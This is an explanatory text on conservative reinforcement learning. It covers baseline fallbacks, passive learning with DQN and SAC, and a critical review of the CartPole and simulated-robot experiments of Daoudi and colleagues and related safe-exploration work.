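If the firm can measure a harm, it can set a separate limit on it. Zuo and Stradi allow several limits at once. For each limit that the candidate might exceed, their agent calculates the probability with which the baseline must run, and it then uses the highest. If the limit on complaints requires the baseline in 30 per cent of episodes and the limit on waste requires it in 80 per cent, the baseline runs in 80 per cent. This works only if the baseline stays below every limit, so a firm that wants to serve 98 per cent of its customers can't fall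 back to a rule that serves 97 per cent.

A limit on total cost also allows one terrible step if the others are harmless. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues make this objection to most safe reinforcement learning, and they measure danger by the worst future moment instead of a sum. A single drone crash is unacceptable, for example, however well the rest of the flight went. Neither kind of limit helps with harm that the firm doesn't record, so the firm also needs people who can see the effects and switch back to the baseline by hand.

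## The learning agent and the two versions that were tested

Each fallback also affects what the agent can learn, because the store then receives an episode from the baseline instead of one from the candidate. Daoudi and colleagues still allow any learning algorithm, and name DQN, SAC and REINFORCE as examples. The evaluator works with any of them, since it needs only a policy and some trajectories, but an algorithm that works with the evaluator can still learn very little in this design. They tested only DQN and SAC, which can both learn from another policy's data.

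### Learning from the baseline's episodes

REINFORCE runs its current policy for an episode and then changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

R(τ) · Σ_h ∇ log π_θ(a_h | s_h)

where R(τ) is the return and ∇ gives the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Actions from episodes with high returns therefore gain the most probability. On average, this raises the policy's value, but only if the policy itself chose the actions.

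A programmer could discard the episodes in which the baseline ran. If α is 0.1 and the candidate's pessimistic estimate L is zero, the candidate runs in one episode out of ten. The system would then have to run 20,000 episodes to give REINFORCE 2,000 to learn from.

Treating the baseline's episodes as the learner's own would be worse. In the warehouse, the baseline's yearly return is nearly always positive, so updates would make the baseline's orders more likely. The learner would end up copying the baseline, so it would pass the test easily without improving on the baseline.

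Importance weights would correct this, but they would give the baseline's data very little influence. If the learner's policy has a 0.5 probability each month of placing the same order as the baseline, a year of baseline data gets a weight of 0.5¹², or 1/4,096.

DQN doesn't have this problem, because it learns from single steps. It moves its estimate Q̂(s, a) towards

r + max_a′ Q̂(s′, a′)

where r is the logged reward and s′ the next state. It doesn't matter which policy chose action a, so the baseline's records are as valid as the learner's own. SAC works in a similar way but uses an action from its current policy in place of the maximum. This is why Daoudi and colleagues recommend a learner of this kind.

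The choice of learner also affects how close the pessimistic estimates are to the true values. Abdelwahed and colleagues measured the average gap between their bootstrap lower bounds and the true values on MountainCar, where returns lie between −200 and 0. With importance sampling, the gap was 28.7 for a policy that imitated the logged actions and 49.0 for one learned by Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimates. With a learned model as the evaluator, the gap was 22.7 for the imitating policy and only 7.9 for the Double DQN policy. So a firm that replaces its learner should check the evaluator again, even though the software doesn't require it.

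### Why another policy's data are hard to learn from

DQN can in principle learn from another policy's data, but in practice it often learns badly. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of Double DQN agents on 57 Atari games. The active agent played the game and learned from the results. The passive agent had the same type of network and trained on the same data in the same order, but had no influence on the active agent's actions. The two networks started from different random weights.

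The active agent learned to play well, while the passive one generally did not. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of the states the active agent visited. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the error grew as training continued.

DQN's targets contain its own estimates, so errors in those estimates could have caused the passive agent's failure. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by giving the passive agent exactly the same targets as the active one. The overestimates disappeared, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. They concluded that the main cause was the network's extrapolation to actions that are rare in the data. An active agent that overestimates an action soon tries it and corrects the error, which a passive agent can't do.

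A conservative agent is active in the episodes that its candidates run and passive during fallbacks. The learner therefore gets feedback mainly on the errors that the evaluator misses. If the evaluator makes the same mistake as the learner, the candidate runs and the learner can correct the mistake, but if the evaluator detects that the candidate is poor, the baseline runs and the learner doesn't get the experience it needs to do so.

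Another of their experiments is even closer to a long run of fallbacks. They trained an agent to play well, froze its policy, and let an exact copy keep training on the frozen policy's data. The copy quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. Starting the learner as a copy of the baseline would therefore help with the first test, but wouldn't by itself keep later candidates from getting worse.

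In the pseudocode for conservative DQN, the learner updates its network after every episode, including those that the baseline ran. The Atari results suggest that these updates may do harm during a long run of fallbacks. When Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent more updates on the same data, its performance fell further. An implementation could reduce or pause the updates until a candidate has run again. This would also help prevent L from falling faster than the budget grows, as described in the previous section.

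### How much of its own data the learner gets

Ostrovski and colleagues also let the passive agent play and mixed its own data into its training. This reduced the problem substantially when the agent's own data made up 10 to 20 per cent of the training data, and eliminated it when the proportion was half.

In the conservative design, this share depends on the slack. The candidate's long-run share of episodes is α J(π_b) / (J(π_b) − L), as given in the previous section. The figures below assume a baseline worth 100.

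| Slack α | Candidate's share of episodes if L = 0 | L needed for a half share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 80 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |

The tightening factor α_r reduces the share further. With α = 0.2 and α_r = 0.5, the first row applies instead of the second.

These are shares of episodes, but DQN trains on single steps, and bad episodes are short on some tasks. Suppose the baseline keeps a pole balanced for 180 steps, while an early candidate drops it after 20. If the candidate runs in one episode out of five, it produces 20 of every 740 steps, or less than 3 per cent of the data.

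A programmer can change the mixture without running the candidate more often. The agent can keep two stores, one for the baseline's episodes and one for the candidates', and draw equally from both for each training batch. The Atari experiment mixed its data in the same way. The benefit may be smaller here than in Atari, because the learner would train very often on its own few records, most of which would come from earlier candidates.

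The baseline's data may also be worse than the active agent's. In the Atari experiment, the other half of the data came from an agent that was learning and exploring, whereas the warehouse's baseline takes no random actions. Ostrovski and colleagues found that the passive agent did better, relative to the active one, when the active agent took more random actions.

In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in groups of agents that explored in different ways and learned from a common store of data. The individual agents could do much worse than an agent trained alone, which the paper attributes to the small share of data that each agent had generated itself. A larger store did not reliably help, and using fewer agents gave up some of the advantages of having several. A method that trains the agents' internal representations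 on one another's tasks showed promise with both discrete and continuous actions.

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) extends the comparison between active and passive agents to learners that build a model of the system. It distinguishes two kinds of passive agent. One can use all of the active agent's data from the beginning, while the other receives the data in their original order. A conservative learner also receives its data in order, but a firm that retrained its learner from scratch would have all the stored data available.

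Passive learning sometimes works. Abdelwahed and colleagues trained several algorithms entirely on data from a partly trained policy. On MountainCar, Double DQN outperformed the policy that had collected the data. On Pendulum, a task with continuous actions, SAC did not outperform that policy, but BCQ and BEAR did. These two algorithms are designed for logged data and keep the learned policy close to the actions in the data. They would suit the early episodes of a conservative agent, when most of the data come from the baseline, though staying close to those actions would slow exploration later.

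### Conservative DQN on CartPole

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns one point for every step until the pole falls or the episode reaches its time limit. Daoudi and colleagues used a DQN with a single layer of 64 units. They took the baseline policy from a training run stopped about halfway to convergence.

The store initially contains steps from the baseline, and the network starts with random weights. Before each episode, the candidate is the policy that usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise takes a random action. The share of random actions falls during training. Fitted Q-evaluation estimates the value of this policy, random actions included, and the bootstrap supplies the margin.

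Daoudi and colleagues compared this agent with ordinary DQN and averaged the results over three runs. At first, ordinary DQN violated the conservative condition by a wide margin, while the conservative version stayed very close to the baseline's performance. The conservative version later reached the maximum return. They describe the loss in performance as small compared with the gain in safety, but give no numbers for either in the text.

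The result shows that the complete loop can work with a neural network on an easy task. CartPole is easy for the evaluator because it has only two actions, so data from a baseline with some randomness would cover both. When Ostrovski and colleagues varied the network on CartPole, the passive agent's disadvantage grew with the number of layers and shrank with their width. The single layer used here may therefore also have helped, although at 64 units it is not especially wide.

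An agent that almost always falls back to the baseline will perform much like it, so staying close to the baseline early on isn't evidence that the evaluator recognised good candidates. Judging that would require knowing how often the candidate ran and how good it was when it did.

### Conservative SAC on two simulated robots

Daoudi and colleagues then moved to HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated robots that have to run or hop forwards. Their actions are continuous forces on the joints. SAC learns a policy that earns a high reward while keeping its actions fairly random, which helps it to explore. Its target for an action's value is

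r + γ · [Q̂(s′, a′) − η log π(a′ | s′)]

where a′ is an action that the current policy might take next, γ is the discount factor and η sets the weight of the bonus for randomness.

SAC's own value estimates include this bonus, so the agent can't use them in the conservative test and needs the separate evaluator, which estimates the reward alone. If the bonus averages 0.2 per step and γ is 0.99, it adds 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20 to SAC's estimated value over a long episode, although the firm earns nothing from it.

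The appendix describes an optional change to SAC that gives less weight to uncertain targets. It multiplies the error on each record by

σ(−T · s) + 0.5

where σ is the logistic function, s is the disagreement between several value estimates and T is a positive constant. The weight is 1 if the estimates agree and approaches 0.5 as the disagreement grows. With T = 10 and s = 0.1, for example, it is 0.77. This reduces the influence of bad targets on the learner, but it doesn't replace the margin in the test.

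The evaluator is an ensemble of five. For both robots, α was 0.2 and the baseline came from a half-finished training run. Daoudi and colleagues set λ, the number of standard deviations subtracted from the average estimate, to 5 for HalfCheetah and 1 for Hopper. They chose the lower value for Hopper because the agent needed more exploration to converge.

They estimated the baseline's value optimistically, with the same λ. This makes λ more powerful than it looks. Suppose the baseline and the candidate both have an average estimate of 100, with a standard deviation of 4. The results for a single episode with no budget are then:

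| | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's pessimistic estimate | 96 | 80 |
| Baseline's optimistic estimate | 104 | 120 |
| Requirement at α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 96 |
| Result | The candidate passes | The candidate fails |

In the test as printed, fallbacks can then reduce the estimated budget, as the previous section explained. At λ = 5, each fallback changes the budget by 80 − 96 = −16, and fallbacks keep reducing it until the ensemble's standard deviation falls below about 2.2. If the agent kept the baseline's original estimate, as the description of the experiment suggests, new data would not reduce that part of the uncertainty.

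The averages again come from three runs. Daoudi and colleagues report that conservative SAC was safe "most of the time" and that complete compliance required the tightening factor α_r. The SAC experiments therefore don't show that an ensemble alone can enforce the condition on tasks of this size.

The two versions compare as follows.

| | Conservative DQN | Conservative SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Task | CartPole | HalfCheetah and Hopper |
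| Actions | Two | Continuous forces |
| Margin | Bootstrap | Ensemble of five, λ = 5 and 1 |
| Slack α | Not stated | 0.2 |
| Baseline | Half-trained agent | Half-trained agent |
| Runs | 3 | 3 |
| Reported safety | Close to the baseline early on | Safe most of the time; α_r needed for full compliance |

### What three runs can establish

Even if an agent had stayed within the limit in all three runs, this would be weak evidence that it rarely violates the limit. An agent that violates the limit in 63 per cent of its runs still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing three runs without a violation. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that violations occur in fewer than 5 per cent of runs would require 59 runs without a violation.

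An average over runs can also hide a violation. If the budgets in three runs are 20, 15 and −10, the average is about 8, even though the agent broke the condition in the third run. The condition has to hold with high probability in each run, so it would be better to report the lowest budget reached in each one.

The experiments are hard to repeat. Daoudi and colleagues state in their checklist that they did not include the code but gave all the instructions needed to reproduce the results. However, the text omits α, δ and the number of resamples for CartPole, and the value of α_r for the robots. It also doesn't specify whether SAC ran with the reduced weights on uncertain targets. The missing code matters especially for CartPole, because it would show whether the agent used fitted Q-iteration, as it does in the published pseudocode.

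The choice of λ is a further weakness. Daoudi and colleagues could lower λ for Hopper after seeing that the agent explored too little, and tighten α after seeing that the agent wasn't fully safe. A firm with a live system would learn this only by losing money.

### A discounted test on long episodes

The deep version uses discounted rewards, so its test measures something different from what the firm earns. Suppose the baseline keeps the Hopper moving for 1,000 steps and earns the same reward at every step. With the common discount factor of 0.99, the first 161 steps make up 80 per cent of the discounted total. A candidate that falls over after 161 steps would pass the test at α = 0.2, even if the evaluator made no errors, but it would earn only 16 per cent of the baseline's return.

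Setting α_r to 0.5 raises the requirement to 90 per cent. The candidate then has to last 230 steps, which still gives only 23 per cent of the return. The half-trained baseline in the experiment may also have fallen early, which would make the difference smaller. A firm that cares about the whole episode should test the undiscounted return, or use a discount factor much closer to 1. With a factor of 0.999, the candidate would have to last about 706 steps at α = 0.2. Returns over such a long horizon are harder to estimate, though, because errors build up over more steps.

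### Did the good baseline help the learner?

Daoudi and colleagues suggest that a good baseline can make learning faster. Their baselines were fairly successful, so the samples covered useful parts of the task that the learner would otherwise have had to find by exploring. They regard this as a positive bias in the experiments and call for further theoretical and practical work on it.

The explanation is plausible, especially for Hopper, where an untrained robot falls almost immediately, so its data include little from later in an episode. It also fits the results of Abdelwahed and colleagues, whose Double DQN agent improved on a partly trained policy using only that policy's data.

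But the gain may come from the data rather than the conservative test. To check this, a comparison would have to give ordinary DQN or SAC the same initial trajectories from the baseline and let it run without the test. If it learned just as fast, the speed would be due to the initial data. The comparison should also count the episodes used to train the baseline. If a learner needs 10,000 episodes to converge and the baseline comes from the first 5,000, a conservative agent that converges in 6,000 episodes has used 11,000 in total.

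A firm's baseline is also likely to provide less informative data than a half-trained agent. The half-trained agent has the same kind of network as the learner and may still choose some actions at random. A rule that an engineer wrote years ago may place the same order in the same situation every time, as in the warehouse, so its data can be much poorer even if it is just as profitable.

### A safeguard without an evaluator

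The experiments compare the conservative agent only with an unconstrained one, so they show that the safeguard has an effect but not that it has to be so complicated. On CartPole, where no return can be negative, a much simpler safeguard is to repeatedly run the baseline for nine episodes and then the learner for one. The nine baseline episodes alone provide 90 per cent of what ten would earn, so the condition holds at α = 0.1 however badly the learner does.

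This schedule is the same as the conservative test with L fixed at zero, so it needs no evaluator, bootstrap or value for δ. The evaluator therefore helps only by raising L above zero, which lets good candidates run more often. With L = 80 and α = 0.1, they could run in half of all episodes instead of a tenth.

A useful experiment would compare the two at the same α and report how many episodes each needs to reach a given return. If the evaluator's margins are very wide, the schedule could be faster, because it guarantees the learner a tenth of the episodes from the start. For tasks with negative returns, the schedule needs a known lower limit on the return. For example, if the baseline's return is 100 and the lowest possible return is −100, the schedule has to run 19 baseline episodes before each learner episode at α = 0.1.

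### Later work in deep reinforcement learning

As of October 2026, the full design appears to have no published replication, application or direct successor. Work on the conservative condition continues in simpler settings. For example, Lin and Moothedath study bandits with linear rewards, where the learner knows the baseline's reward in advance in every round.

The framework of Abdelwahed and colleagues comes closest, since it combines a learner, an off-policy evaluator and a bootstrap lower bound. But their learner doesn't act until it passes the test, and the existing policy collects all the data. The firm then switches once, instead of choosing between the two policies before every episode. This avoids losses from failed exploration, but the learner can't get data on actions that the existing policy never takes.

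Their evidence is stronger than that for conservative DQN and SAC. They averaged over 40 runs and calculated each policy's true value from 1,000 episodes in the simulator. But the policies that collected the data were again partly trained agents, so this evidence doesn't show how well the approach works with a rigid rule either.

Paul Daoudi had also worked on another way to use a trusted policy. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides*, Daoudi, Robu and colleagues (2023) observe that engineers often have a controller that works well in only part of the state space, such as a rule that steers a machine away from a dangerous region. In their method, an expert supplies this *local guide* and a confidence value between 0 and 1 for every state.

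In the simplest version, the guide acts wherever its confidence is above a threshold, and the learner acts everywhere else. This protects the system from the first episode onward, but the agent can never do better than the guide where the guide acts. Daoudi, Robu and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that learns small changes to the guide's actions. They report improvements in all the environments they tried, especially early in learning.

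In the warehouse, the manager might be sure that no order is needed when four or more items are in stock, and leave the other decisions to the learner. The learner would then get its own data in every month with low stock, instead of waiting for whole episodes. But this arrangement doesn't limit the total loss, because the guide won't intervene if the learner places bad orders whenever stock is low.

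*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also lets a trusted policy take over during an episode, but bases the decision on the uncertainty in a learned model. The agent switches to a cautious prior policy at the last point where doing so still keeps expected costs acceptable. Early in learning, even a safe policy can trigger the switch, because the model doesn't yet contain enough information to confirm that the policy is safe. The paper's analysis therefore bounds how often the prior takes over. The safety limit applies to expected costs, so a firm that wanted to protect its earnings would still need a condition on the return.
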